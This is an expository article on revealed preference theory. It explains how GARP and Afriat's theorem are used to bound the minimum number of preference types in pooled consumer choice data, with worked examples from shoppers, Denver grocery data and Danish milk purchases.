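# Revealed-preference bounds on the minimum number of preference types in choice data

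## What it means for several people to share one preference

Economists use revealed preference theory to infer what people prefer from what they choose. They developed it to test whether one consumer's recorded purchases are consistent with a single, unchanging set of tastes. They can apply the same test to a survey of many households by treating all the purchases as if one shopper had made them and looking for contradictions. If there are none, a single preference is enough to explain everyone's purchases. Otherwise, the question is how few preferences would be enough.

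Revealed-preference methods can count preference types without a formula for utility or an assumption about how tastes are distributed in the population. As Surana (2025) recounts in *How different are we?*, Gross used revealed-preference conditions in 1995 to test whether a cross-section of people could have the same tastes. For samples that fail such a test, Crawford and Pendakur (2013), in *How many types are there?*, and Cosaert (2019), in *What Types are There?*, developed ways to find the smallest number of types that would explain the data. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler had posed a closely related problem in 2002, which was to find the smallest number of preferences that would account for all the choices of one person whose choices conflict.

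### What a choice reveals

In economics, a preference is a ranking of all the options, with ties allowed. The ranking is transitive, so a person who likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, also likes x at least as much as z. Choice data record which option a person took and which others they could have taken. In a restaurant, the alternatives are the other dishes on the menu. In a shop, they are all the other bundles of goods that would have cost no more than the shopper spent, so the analyst needs only prices and quantities to identify them. Pooled choices are the choices of several people treated as if one person had made them.

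A preference rationalises a dataset if every chosen option is at least as good, by that preference, as everything else that was available. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a consumer who is indifferent between all bundles could have made any purchases. Economists exclude total indifference because it would explain everyone's purchases at once. For shopping data, the usual restriction is that more is better, or a weaker condition called local non-satiation, which requires that close to any bundle there is another that the person likes more. For choices from short menus, the simplest restriction is to allow only rankings, which are strict orders of all the options from best to worst.

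Observation $t$ records the prices $p^t$ and the bundle $x^t$ bought at those prices. The bundle $x^t$ is revealed preferred to another bundle $y$ if $y$ cost no more, that is, if $p^t \cdot y \le p^t \cdot x^t$. It is strictly revealed preferred if $y$ cost less. In that case, the shopper could have bought $y$ with money left over, and so could also have afforded something slightly better than $y$. The shopper chose $x^t$ instead, so $x^t$ must be strictly better than $y$.

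### WARP, GARP and Afriat's theorem

The weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) requires that, for any two observations $s$ and $t$, if $x^t$ is revealed preferred to $x^s$, then $x^s$ is not strictly revealed preferred to $x^t$. The generalised axiom (GARP) extends this requirement to chains of any length. If each bundle in a chain is revealed preferred to the next, the last must not be strictly revealed preferred to the first. A WARP violation is therefore a GARP violation with only two bundles.

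Anyone who maximises utility, and always wants a little more, obeys GARP. In 1967 Afriat proved the converse, which is much less obvious. In the version that Dziewulski and colleagues give, the theorem concerns any finite set of purchases, and the following four statements are either all true or all false:

1. Some locally non-satiated preference rationalises the data.
2. The data satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers $u^t$ and positive numbers $\lambda^t$, one of each per observation, such that $u^s \le u^t + \lambda^t p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t)$ for every pair of observations $s$ and $t$.
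4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalises the data.

To prove one direction, suppose a utility function rationalises the data but a forbidden chain exists. Utility never rises from one bundle in the chain to the next, so the last bundle has no more utility than the first. But the last bundle must also have strictly more utility than the first, which is a contradiction.

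The other direction is a construction. If there are no forbidden chains, one can sort the purchases into layers from best to worst, with bundles that the data tie together in the same layer. Now work downwards. Give the bundles in each new layer a utility number $u$ low enough to satisfy the inequalities that come from the layers above. Then choose $\lambda$, which one can think of as the value of an extra unit of money to that shopper, high enough that the extra cost of any better bundle outweighs its extra utility. A high enough $\lambda$ always exists, because every bundle in a higher layer cost strictly more than the shopper spent. (Had it been affordable, the purchase would have been revealed preferred to it, and would not be in a lower layer.)

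These numbers give a utility function. Each observation $t$ gives an estimate of what any bundle $x$ is worth, $u^t + \lambda^t p^t \cdot (x - x^t)$, and the utility of $x$ is the lowest of these estimates. The estimate from observation $t$ is at most $u^t$ for any bundle the shopper could afford then and exactly $u^t$ for the bundle bought, so no affordable bundle has higher utility than the one bought.

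The inequalities in the third statement are linear, so a computer can check them quickly for any given group of people. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) presents them as a way of fitting the data to the first-order conditions for an optimum. The theorem also shows that a concave utility function can explain any purchases that a locally non-satiated preference can explain. Assuming concavity (roughly, diminishing returns) therefore doesn't change the number of types an analyst counts.

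The theorem applies whether the purchases come from one person or several, because an observation consists only of a list of prices and a basket. If the pooled purchases of ten people, one basket each, satisfy GARP, then there is a single well-behaved utility function under which each basket was the best its buyer could afford. In this sense the ten people can share a preference, though they may in fact have ten different preferences that their purchases do not distinguish.

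### Three shoppers

Suppose a shop sells apples and pears, and three people each buy one basket of fruit. Shopper A pays 1 per apple and 2 per pear, and buys one apple and two pears. Shopper B pays 2 per apple and 1 per pear, and buys two apples and one pear. Shopper C pays 1 for each apple or pear, and buys three of each. The table shows the cost of every basket at every shopper's prices.

| Shopper | Prices (apples, pears) | Basket bought | Cost of A's basket | Cost of B's basket | Cost of C's basket |
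|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| B | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| C | (1, 1) | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 6 |

A spent 5 and could have bought B's basket for 4, so A's basket is strictly revealed preferred to B's. B also spent 5 and could have bought A's basket for 4, so B's basket is strictly revealed preferred to A's. The two purchases therefore violate WARP, and A and B cannot share a preference. Afriat's inequalities also have no solution here. They require $u_B \le u_A - \lambda_A$ and $u_A \le u_B - \lambda_B$, and adding the two gives $0 \le -\lambda_A - \lambda_B$, which is impossible because $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ must be positive.

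C could share a preference with either A or B. C could have afforded both of the other baskets, but neither A nor B could have afforded C's, so no contradiction can arise. For example, A and C could both value each of the first two pears at two apples and every pear after that at one. At A's prices a pear costs as much as two apples, so someone with these tastes is content to buy two pears and has no reason to buy a third. At C's prices the same person wants at least two pears and does not mind how the rest of the money is divided, so three of each is as good as any other basket they can afford. With apples and pears swapped, the description fits B and C.

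Contradictions can be narrower than the one between A and B. Castillo and Freer's *Revealed Differences* gives a pair of purchases in which the first shopper spends exactly 1 and could have bought the second shopper's bundle for the same amount at the same prices. The first purchase alone is compatible with a tie between the bundles. But the second shopper spent 2.25 when the first bundle would have cost 1.375, which reveals a strict preference for the second bundle, so the pair violates WARP.

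The argument assumes that leftover money can be spent. Dziewulski and colleagues describe purchases where this fails. Someone buys one unit of good 1 at a price of 3 when good 2 costs 2, and one unit of good 2 at a price of 3 when good 1 costs 2. This violates WARP. But if both goods come only in whole units and there is nothing else to buy, the 1 saved by choosing the cheaper good is worthless, so a person who likes the two goods equally could make both purchases. The purchases do conflict if the leftover money can be spent on something divisible, even something the analyst never observes.

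### Agreement in pairs is not enough

With two goods, WARP and GARP are equivalent, so if every shopper makes one purchase, a group can share a preference exactly when no two of their purchases conflict. This does not always hold with three or more goods.

Three people each choose once between two of the options x, y and z. Ann picks x over y, Bo picks y over z, and Cy picks z over x. Ann and Bo can share the ranking x, y, z. Bo and Cy can share y, z, x, and Cy and Ann can share z, x, y. No ranking fits all three people, because it would have to put x above y, y above z and z above x. Their pooled choices satisfy WARP but violate GARP.

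The same cycle can occur in a shop as soon as there are three goods. Give each of three shoppers a budget of 2:

- The first faces prices (2, 1, 3) and buys one unit of good 1. A unit of good 2 would have cost less, and a unit of good 3 was out of reach.
- The second faces prices (3, 2, 1) and buys one unit of good 2, when good 3 was cheaper and good 1 unaffordable.
- The third faces prices (1, 3, 2) and buys one unit of good 3, when good 1 was cheaper and good 2 unaffordable.

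The choices of any two of these shoppers are consistent with each other, but the choices of all three together are not. Crawford and Tian (2026) point out in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that cycles longer than two become relevant with three or more goods, where GARP is the right test and WARP is only a necessary condition.

### The minimum type count

Suppose there are $n$ people, and let $D_i$ be the set of choices person $i$ made. A consistent partition puts each person in exactly one of the groups $G_1, \dots, G_k$, so that for each group a single preference rationalises the members' pooled choices. For shopping data, this means that the union of the sets $D_i$ within each group satisfies GARP. For choices from menus, it means that each group has a ranking that places every option a member chose above the other options on that menu. The minimum type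 count is the smallest $k$ for which a consistent partition exists. If one person's own choices violate GARP, no consistent partition exists, because that person cannot belong to any group. This problem does not arise in surveys with one purchase per person, because a single purchase cannot violate GARP.

The minimum type count for the three shoppers is 2. Both {A, C} with {B} and {A} with {B, C} achieve it, so we cannot tell from the count which type C belongs to. Castillo and Freer note that in their version of the problem, too, the assignment of people to types is not unique, but the size of the smallest partition is always well defined.

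The exact count can be hard to find in a large sample because there are so many ways to divide people into groups, but an analyst can bound it from above and below. The lower bound comes from people who all conflict with one another. Each of them needs a different group, so seven such people imply at least seven types. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, uses a version of this for menus. If $K$ people choose $K$ different options, and all of those options were on all $K$ menus, then at least $K$ rankings are needed to explain their choices. For example, if ten diners order ten different dishes from one menu, explaining their orders takes at least ten rankings.

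Any partition of the sample into groups that each pass GARP gives an upper bound on the minimum number of types, however the analyst found it. If there are nine such groups, the minimum is nine or less. When the lower and upper bounds are equal, the minimum is known exactly. For example, A and B conflict, so the shoppers need at least two types, and the partition into {A, C} and {B} shows that two are enough.

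The lower and upper bounds can differ. No two of Ann, Bo and Cy conflict, so the largest set of mutually conflicting people among them has one member, and the lower bound is 1. The correct count is 2, but finding it requires testing all three together. Even without longer cycles, the largest set of mutually conflicting people may be smaller than the number of groups needed. Cosaert shows that the minimum number of groups free of WARP violations is the chromatic number of a graph whose edges join conflicting people.

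### From the count to the true number of types

Suppose the population contains $K$ preferences, each person always keeps to one of them, and nobody makes a mistake. Grouping people by their true preference then gives a consistent partition with at most $K$ groups, because each group's true preference rationalises its pooled choices. The minimum type count is therefore at most $K$, so under these conditions it is a lower bound on the true number of types.

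Both conditions are restrictive. Mistakes can make the choices of people with identical tastes conflict, pushing the count of types above the true number. Real shoppers are also not especially consistent. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, found that supermarket choices were more random than choices in experiments, and that their consistency varied with the season, the time of day and discounts.

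Even when people choose without error, the bound can be lower than the true number of types, and adding more people does not always fix this. Liang gives an example with three options and three true rankings: x, y, z; x, z, y; and z, y, x. Suppose each person makes one choice from some menu. Anyone with the second ranking makes a choice that also fits one of the other two. They choose x from any menu that contains it, as someone with the first ranking would, and z over y, as someone with the third would. Two rankings therefore explain every choice, so the count is at most 2 however many people are sampled. The count becomes 3 if everyone chooses once between x and y and once between y and z. People with the first ranking then choose x and y, those with the second choose x and z, and those with the third choose y and z. No single ranking fits any two of these combinations.

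Shopping data can be even less informative. If everyone faces the same prices, the count is 1 however different the baskets are, because a person who cared only about a basket's total value at those prices would be willing to buy any of them. Such tastes are absurd, but GARP allows ties and so cannot rule them out. A stricter condition, the strong axiom of revealed preference (SARP), does not allow ties and would separate two people who spent the same amount at the same prices on different baskets. A low count may therefore reflect either similar tastes or a test with low power, meaning one that is unlikely to detect different preferences when they exist.

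The data set no matching upper bound on the number of types. As long as each person's own choices are consistent, giving everyone a separate preference always explains the data. Any number of types between the minimum and the number of people also works, because splitting a consistent group in two never creates a contradiction. Surana accepts that a unique type for each individual is plausible, but prefers a small number of types on grounds of Occam's razor, because a simpler model is more useful for predicting demand and assessing welfare. That usefulness is a reason to work with few types, but it isn't evidence that the population has few.

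Adding data can raise the minimum number of types but never lower it. Any consistent partition of the larger dataset stays consistent when the new observations are deleted, because deleting choices cannot create a cycle. Deletion also cannot add groups, so the original dataset needs no more types than the larger one. This holds whether the new observations come from new people or from further choices by the same people.

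One extra purchase by shopper C can raise the minimum type count from 2 to 3. Suppose C returns to the shop, again finds both fruits priced at 1, and buys 1.6 units of each for 3.2. A's basket and B's basket would each have cost 3, so C's new basket is strictly revealed preferred to both. At A's prices, and also at B's, the new basket costs 4.8. A and B each spent 5, so their baskets are strictly revealed preferred to C's. C now conflicts with both A and B, who already conflict with each other, so no two of the three can share a type.

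## Household budgets: testing whether one preference fits everyone

Contradictions among three shoppers are easy to find by hand. A survey of 1,000 households has about half a million pairs and far more possible chains, so analysts use an algorithm.

### Running the test

Suppose a survey records one basket from each of $n$ households. The pooled test has three steps:

1. Make a table with a row and a column for every household. For each pair, work out what household $j$'s basket would have cost at household $i$'s prices. If $i$ spent at least that much, enter a 1 in row $i$, column $j$, because $i$'s basket is revealed preferred to $j$'s. Mark the entry as strict if $i$ spent more.
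2. Add the preferences that follow from chains, using Warshall's algorithm. Take each household $k$ in turn as a possible middle link. For every pair $i$ and $j$, enter a 1 in row $i$, column $j$ if row $i$ has a 1 in column $k$ and row $k$ has a 1 in column $j$.
3. Look for a pair with a 1 in row $i$, column $j$ of the completed table and a strict entry in row $j$, column $i$ of the original one. Any such pair violates GARP. If there is none, Afriat's theorem guarantees that one preference rationalises all the baskets.

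The second step needs only one pass through the households. Once the first $k$ households have been processed, the table contains every chain whose middle links all come from those $k$. A longer chain that runs through household $k+1$ splits there into two shorter chains, both already in the table.

In the earlier example of three shoppers who each bought one unit of a different good, the original table has strict entries for the first shopper over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. From the first two of these, the algorithm adds an entry for the first shopper over the third. That entry and the strict entry for the third over the first together violate GARP.

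The first and third steps need about $n^2$ comparisons and the second about $n^3$, so doubling the sample multiplies the work by roughly eight. For 1,000 households, the second step takes about a billion simple operations, which a computer can do in seconds. Dean and Martin (2011) recommend the same procedure, under the name Floyd-Warshall, as an easy way to check a dataset in *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data*.

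### When the test cannot fail

Recall that when every household faces the same prices, one preference can explain whatever they buy. To prove this from GARP, call the common prices $p$. One basket is revealed preferred to another only if it cost at least as much at those prices. Spending therefore never rises along a chain from $x^1$ to $x^m$:

$$p \cdot x^1 \ge p \cdot x^2 \ge \dots \ge p \cdot x^m.$$

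A violation would require $x^m$ to be strictly revealed preferred to $x^1$, which means $p \cdot x^m > p \cdot x^1$. That contradicts the inequality above.

The same proof works if one household pays, say, 10% more than another for everything, because the 10% cancels from both sides of each comparison. The test can therefore detect different tastes only when households face different relative prices.

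Households in one town in one month pay similar prices, so analysts often have to pool purchases from different places or dates to get enough price variation. Dean and Martin, for example, used grocery records from Denver and gave every household the same price for each category of goods in a given month. Any revealed-preference cycle therefore had to include purchases from at least two months. A test on such data assumes that tastes are shared by all households and stable over time.

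People with similar preferences can also look different if analysts assume that everyone paid the same prices. If a survey records only what each household spent on a good, analysts can estimate quantities by dividing by an average price, but the estimate is wrong for any household that paid more or less than the average. *Price Heterogeneity* (2022) examines the possibility that consumers share one utility function but face different prices.

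### Crossing budgets and power

Two households' choices can contradict a single shared preference only if the households faced different relative prices. With two goods, their budget lines must also cross, because otherwise one household could not have afforded the other's basket.

Shopper A spent 5 when apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and shopper B spent 5 when apples cost 2 and pears cost 1. A could have bought anything from zero to five apples, spending the rest on pears. B could have afforded A's basket only if it contained at most 5/3 apples, which is true on a third of A's budget line. By symmetry, A could have afforded B's basket on a third of B's line. If both shoppers had picked points on their lines uniformly at random, their choices would have conflicted with probability 1/9. Shopper C spent 6 when both fruits cost 1, so C's budget line lies outside A's, and A's and C's choices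 could not have conflicted, whatever they bought.

In 1987 Bronars proposed measuring a test's power by simulation. The analyst replaces every purchase with a random one from the same budget, runs the test, repeats this many times and reports how often the simulated data fail. Surana ran 1,000 simulations for each person in a sample from a long-running American survey, to measure the power of a test of whether that person's own choices were consistent. The average power was 0.69, but it ranged from 0.02 to 0.94. At the low end, random choices almost always pass, so passing is very weak evidence of consistent preferences.

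Bronars's benchmark uses uniformly random purchases to represent irrational behaviour, but in a survey with one purchase per person it can also represent rational people with very different tastes. People with Cobb-Douglas preferences, a standard textbook form, spend a fixed share of their budget on each good whatever the prices. If their preferred shares are spread evenly over all the possibilities, their purchases look exactly like uniformly random ones. For such a survey, Bronars's measure therefore gives the chance of detecting very large differences in taste. The chance can be much lower if most people have similar tastes.

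Echenique, Lee and Shum note that GARP can also have low power when spending varies a lot relative to prices. Rich households can then afford poor households' baskets, but not the other way round. To increase power, Famulari's *A Household-Based, Nonparametric Test of Demand Theory* (1995) calculated the violation rate among pairs of purchases with similar total spending. The purchases of similar households were generally consistent with common preferences. This is stronger evidence than if the whole sample had passed, because these pairs had more opportunity to conflict.

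Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, derive a sample size sufficient to detect a deviation from rationality of a given size with a given probability, without choosing a random benchmark. They assume that the analyst samples prices and incomes at random, and that demand never responds too sharply to a small change in either. With enough observations, any demand function that fits the data must then be close to the true one. If the true function is far from every rational demand function, no rational function can fit, and the test will reject. Calculating this sample size requires a limit on how sharply demand can respond, which is hard to know in practice. The results also concern one decision-maker with one demand function, so they don't directly give the power of a test on pooled households.

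### Many goods

One might expect a test with more goods to be harder to pass, because there is more to disagree about. Crawford and Tian prove that the opposite is true in the long run. In their example with two goods and two crossing budgets, random purchases satisfy GARP about 82% of the time. Adding a third good raises this to 95%. In general, for a fixed number of purchases and $K$ goods, the probability that random purchases pass is at least

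$$1 - C e^{-cK},$$

where $C$ depends only on the number of purchases and $c$ is a positive constant. The result requires that price ratios stay within fixed limits and that relative prices continue to differ as the number of goods grows.

To see why it holds, let $r_i^k$ be the price household $i$ pays for good $k$, as a fraction of that household's total spending. Let $w_j^k$ be the share of household $j$'s spending that goes on good $k$. At $i$'s prices, $j$'s basket would cost the following fraction of what $i$ spent:

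$$\sum_k w_j^k \, \frac{r_i^k}{r_j^k}.$$

This is a weighted average of price ratios, and $i$ could have afforded the basket if this average is at most 1. Around a cycle, the ratios for any one good multiply to 1, because each household's price appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. An arithmetic mean is never smaller than a geometric mean, so when relative prices differ, the simple average of the ratios exceeds 1 for at least one link in the cycle. That link can exist only if the basket is tilted towards goods with low ratios. A random basket with many goods spreads spending across them, so its weighted average is close to the simple average and rarely falls to 1 or below.

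Crawford and Tian simulated random choices with prices that varied about as much as in Denver grocery data. With ten purchases, random choices passed the revealed-preference test more than 90% of the time once there were nine goods. With 50 purchases, they passed 95% of the time at 20 goods. The test rejected random choices more often when relative prices varied less, because budgets then cross more often. With 25 purchases, random choices passed 90% of the time at 14 goods. Halving the spread of prices raised that number to 42 goods.

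These results don't show that a large pooled survey has no power. The theorem assumes a fixed number of purchases, and $C$ is already about a million for ten purchases. The simulations use at most 50 purchases, while a survey may contain thousands.

Real households also spread their spending less evenly than random simulated ones. When Dean and Martin divided groceries into 38 categories, random purchases produced hardly any violations, fewer than the households' actual purchases did. This made the test seem to lose power, largely because the simulated households bought a little of everything, while the real ones bought from only about eight categories in an average month. When Dean and Martin instead drew the simulated spending shares from those they observed, the simulated data had more violations than the real data.

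Analysts can also restore power by assuming that people have a separate sub-preference for each group of goods. In Crawford and Tian's simulations with 24 goods and ten purchases, random choices satisfied GARP 99.96% of the time. When the choices also had to satisfy GARP within each of six groups of four goods, they passed only 7% of the time. But people who share a preference may fail this stricter test if, for example, how much they like bread depends on how much cheese they have.

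### Measuring contradictions in money

A single careless purchase can make a large survey fail GARP. *Testing Data for Consistency with Revealed Preference* (Gross, 1995) developed a test of common tastes that accounts for the size of the failure. The test statistic is based on an estimate of the fraction of spending that consumers would be wasting if they all had the same utility function. It rises with the proportion of people whose tastes differ and with how much those tastes differ. Gross proposed using the bootstrap to estimate how the statistic varies by chance, by recalculating it on many samples drawn from the original data.

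Afriat's efficiency index is a common way of measuring this kind of waste. For a number $e$ between 0 and 1, count $x^t$ as revealed preferred to $y$ only if

$$p^t \cdot y \le e \, p^t \cdot x^t.$$

At $e = 1$ this is the usual definition of revealed preference. At $e = 0.95$, a purchase reveals a preference only over baskets that would have saved the shopper at least 5%. The index is the largest $e$ at which the data satisfy GARP. At that $e$, $1 - e$ is the share of their budgets that people would have to be willing to waste to share one preference. A and B each spent 5 and could have bought the other's basket for 4, so their index is 0.8 and they would have to be willing to waste a fifth of their money.

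People with very different tastes can still have an index close to 1. Surana repeats a 1991 example from Gross in which two people each have 1,000 to spend. The first faces prices of 99 and 101 for goods 1 and 2 and spends 90% on good 2. The second faces prices of 100 and 100 and spends 90% on good 1. Their tastes are nearly opposite, and their purchases violate WARP. But each could have bought the other's basket for about 992, so the index is 0.992, and a tolerance of 1% would put them in the same type.

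The index could not have been much lower in this example because neither person's price for either good is more than about 1% below the other's. Any basket that costs one of them 1,000 costs the other at least 990, so the index is at least 0.99 whatever they buy. The common-prices result is the extreme case, where the index is always 1. A tolerance of 5% may be reasonable for budgets that cross at steep angles, but it makes the test useless when prices differ by less than 5%.

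*Are consumers rational?* notes that there was no established method for deciding how high the index must be. It proposes taking random choice as the null hypothesis and accepting approximate utility maximisation only if the index is higher than random choice would plausibly produce. This test accounts for the budgets, because random choices in Gross's example would also score at least 0.99.

### Thirty shoppers in Denver

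Dean and Martin measured contradictions in money and compared the result with random choice. They defined the strength of a revealed preference as the amount the shopper would have saved by buying the other basket. They then found the set of revealed preferences with the smallest total strength whose deletion left no cycles, and divided that strength by total spending. For A and B, either preference can be deleted, and each has a strength of 1 out of total spending of 10, so the measure is 10%. Unlike the basic GARP test, this calculation is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case, and they could compute it for roughly 700 purchases.

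Dean and Martin tested for common preferences among 30 people who lived alone, had jobs and were under 40. Each person contributed 24 monthly baskets of drinks, meals and snacks, making 720 in all. Individually, they were close to consistent, with an average inconsistency measure of 0.11%. The table shows the results of pooling their purchases.

| Pooled group | Baskets | Actual purchases | Average for random purchases |
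|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 people | 720 | 11.98% | 8.12% |
| 15 women | 360 | 3.00% | 4.18% |
| 15 men | 360 | 7.37% | 4.03% |

Some of the increase from 0.11% to 11.98% would have happened anyway, because 720 baskets allow far more comparisons than 24. Simulating random purchases from the same budgets accounts for this, and the pooled purchases did worse than all 50 simulations. Dean and Martin conclude that these people did not have the same preferences.

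Part of the gap between 12% and 8% may reflect where people's baskets tend to lie on the budget rather than how much their tastes differ, because Dean and Martin compared the pooled purchases only with uniform choice. In a separate check on individual households, they found about 50% more violations in simulated purchases when they drew spending shares from the observed ones instead of uniformly. The comparison between one person's 0.11% and the group's 11.98% depends on the number of baskets but not on the benchmark.

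Dean and Martin consider common preferences a reasonable assumption for the women, whose pooled purchases were more consistent than most of the simulations. That consistency is weak evidence of a shared preference, because the purchases still contained cycles and a group with several fairly similar preferences could also be more consistent than random choice.

Dean and Martin got a different result when they pooled 893 observations from a British survey, covering households in Greater London between 1993 and 1999. The measure was about half the average for random choice, and lower than in any simulation. They suggest that people may agree more about broad categories. The British data divided spending into food, other non-durable goods and services, while everything in the Denver data was food or drink. If they are right, whether a study finds common preferences depends on how finely it divides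 goods.

### Allowing any mixture of preferences

When a pooled test rejects a single preference, an analyst can try to divide the sample into a few groups, each consistent with one preference, as Crawford and Pendakur did with Danish milk purchases. An analyst can also allow any number of preferences from the start and test whether some mixture of them could have produced the data. According to *Revealed Price Preference* (Deb, Kitamura and colleagues, 2018), McFadden and Richter worked out the theory of this random-utility test in 1991, and Kitamura and Stoye later developed a version that allows for sampling error.

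The test suits surveys that question different people each year. The analyst never sees the same person at two sets of prices, but knows what fraction of people chose each kind of basket at each set of prices. The main assumption is that the mix of preferences in the population stays the same from year to year.

Suppose one large sample faces A's budget and another faces B's. Call a basket on one budget line "shared" if the other budget could also have paid for it. A fraction $s$ of the first sample and a fraction $t$ of the second choose shared baskets. A rational person would not choose a shared basket on both budgets, since that would violate WARP. (This ignores the single point where the lines cross.) That leaves three patterns of behaviour: choosing a shared basket only on A's budget, only on B's, or on neither. If $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ are the proportions of people who follow each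 pattern, they must satisfy

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} v_1 \\ v_2 \\ v_3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} s \\ 1-s \\ t \\ 1-t \end{pmatrix}.$$

The only solution is $v_1 = s$, $v_2 = t$ and $v_3 = 1 - s - t$. Proportions cannot be negative, so the data pass if $s + t \le 1$.

If 60% choose a shared basket on A's budget and 30% do so on B's, the data pass the random-utility test, with preference types in proportions of 60%, 30% and 10%. The pooled test would reject these data, because anyone who chose a shared basket on A's budget conflicts with anyone who did so on B's. If both figures are 60%, the data also fail the random-utility test, because at least 20% of the population would have to choose a shared basket on both budgets and so contradict themselves.

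With more budgets, the lines cut one another into more pieces, and the matrix $A$ has one column for every combination of pieces that a rational person could choose. The analyst looks for non-negative weights $v$ such that $Av$ equals the vector of observed frequencies. Sample frequencies rarely fit exactly, so Kitamura and Stoye's procedure tests whether sampling error could explain the discrepancy.

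Passing the test does not reveal how many preference types there are. Different weights may fit the same frequencies, and each column can stand for any number of preferences that the budgets cannot distinguish. Finding the smallest mixture that fits is a separate problem. Passing also does not show that everyone is rational. Hoderlein and Stoye (2014), in *Revealed Preferences in a Heterogeneous Population*, show that such data can only bound the fraction of people who violate WARP. In the example with 60% and 30%, that fraction could be anything from zero to 30%.

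If the data fail the test by more than sampling error can explain, no number of rational types can account for them, provided that the mix of preferences was the same in every sample. Researchers sometimes want to test that condition itself. Hubner (2026), in *It's complicated*, adapts Kitamura and Stoye's statistic to test whether single people and people in couples have the same mix of preferences, and rejects that hypothesis in Dutch, Russian and Spanish data. Single and partnered people may have different preferences, so the rejection does not imply that anyone chose irrationally.

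McFadden and Richter's version requires large samples of people who face the same prices and spend the same amount, which real surveys never provide. Kitamura and Stoye therefore had to estimate what people would have bought at the median level of spending. Deb and colleagues avoid this step by using a model in which consumers weigh the goods they buy against the money they give up, and so have preferences over prices. For example, someone who buys one unit of fresh produce and four pizzas for 6, at prices of 2 and 1, would be better off if both prices were 1, because the same basket would then cost 5. Checking these price preferences for cycles is equivalent to dividing every basket by its cost, so that everyone spends exactly 1, and then testing GARP.

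Household spending data from Britain and Canada supported this model. Deb and colleagues used the model, which allows any number of preferences in the population, to estimate what percentage of households gained or lost from price changes. The lower and upper bounds on these percentages were almost always less than ten percentage points apart.

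## Danish milk purchases: grouping 500 households into types

Crawford and Pendakur looked for the smallest number of preference types that could explain the milk purchases of 500 Danish households, whereas a random-utility test allows any number. Four or five types were enough to rationalise every purchase, which they call "remarkably few" for a sample of that size.

### The data

The data cover six kinds of milk. According to Liang, each observation consists of the total quantity of each kind that one household bought in a month, along with the six prices. The main sample has 500 observations, one per household, so any inconsistency must be between the choices of different households.

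Milk suits this method for several reasons. Fresh milk spoils quickly, so a household's purchases in a month are close to its consumption. With a product that keeps, such as flour, stocking up during a sale can look like a change in taste from one month to the next. Most households also buy milk every month. The varieties differ in simple ways, mainly in fat content and whether they are organic, so the analyst can treat each one as a separate good instead of combining unlike products.

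Studying milk alone requires assuming separability, which means that how a household ranks different baskets of milk doesn't depend on what else it buys. The relevant budget is then what the household spent on milk. Under this assumption, the minimum number of types for milk is also a lower bound on the number for all purchases, because households with the same preferences over everything also have the same preferences over milk.

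Monthly totals combine purchases made at different prices. A household might buy whole milk one week, when it is cheap, and skimmed milk the next, when that is cheap. It faced two budgets, but the data contain only one basket and one average price for each kind of milk. The analyst also needs prices for the kinds a household did not buy, to work out what other households' baskets would have cost it. Errors in these prices can create false conflicts or hide real ones.

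### Finding an upper bound

Crawford and Pendakur calculated upper and lower bounds on the minimum number of types, because no computer could check every way of grouping 500 households. The procedures described here are simple ways to find such bounds and may differ in detail from the ones they used.

For an upper bound:

1. Put the households in some order, and start a group with the first.
2. Take the next household and try the existing groups in turn. Add it to the first group whose pooled purchases still satisfy GARP when they include its basket.
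3. If there is no such group, start a new one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every household has a group, then count the groups.

Every final group satisfies GARP, so this number of types is enough. The procedure is called greedy because it places each household without considering later ones and never moves it afterwards.

Consider four invented households that buy only whole and skimmed milk. The table shows what each basket would have cost at each household's prices.

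| Household | Prices (whole, skimmed) | Litres bought | Cost of basket 1 | Cost of basket 2 | Cost of basket 3 | Cost of basket 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (15, 5) | 35 | 25 | 45 | 40 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | (5, 15) | 25 | 35 | 30 | 50 |
| 3 | (2, 1) | (20, 5) | 35 | 25 | 45 | 40 |
| 4 | (1, 2) | (10, 20) | 25 | 35 | 30 | 50 |

Households 1 and 2 each spent 35 and could have bought the other's basket for 25, so they conflict. Households 2 and 3 conflict in the same way, as do households 3 and 4. No other pair conflicts. For example, household 4 could have afforded household 1's basket, but household 1 was 5 short of affording household 4's. With only two goods, a group is consistent if no two of its members conflict.

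If the procedure takes the households in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, it puts household 1 in the first group and household 2 in a second. Household 3 can join household 1, and household 4 can join household 2. The result is two groups, which is the minimum because households 1 and 2 conflict.

In the order 1, 4, 2, 3, household 4 joins household 1 because they do not conflict. Household 2 conflicts with household 1 and starts a second group. Household 3 conflicts with household 4 in the first group and household 2 in the second, so it needs a third. Putting households 1 and 4 together excludes both 2 and 3 from that group, and those two cannot share a group with each other. Six of the 24 possible orders end with three groups.

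Some order of the households always gives the minimum number of groups. One such order lists all the members of the first group in a smallest consistent partition, then all the members of the second, and so on. The procedure puts everyone from the first group together. Members of the second group either fit in with them or go into the procedure's second group, which contains only members of their own group and so stays consistent when they join. The same reasoning applies to each later group, so the procedure never needs more groups than the partition has. Nobody knows this order in advance, but an analyst can try many random orders and keep the smallest result. Each result is a valid upper bound, so extra runs can only improve the bound.

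Another greedy method is to find the largest group that one preference can rationalise, set it aside, and repeat with the remaining households. This also estimates how many households one, two or three types could explain. But it can go wrong in the same way. In the example, the largest consistent groups have two members, and {1, 4} is one of them. Choosing it leaves households 2 and 3, which need separate groups.

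### Finding a lower bound

Households that all conflict with one another need separate types, so a lower bound comes from finding as many of them as possible:

1. Choose a household to start with.
2. Go through the others in some order, keeping each one that conflicts directly with every household kept so far.
3. Count the households kept.

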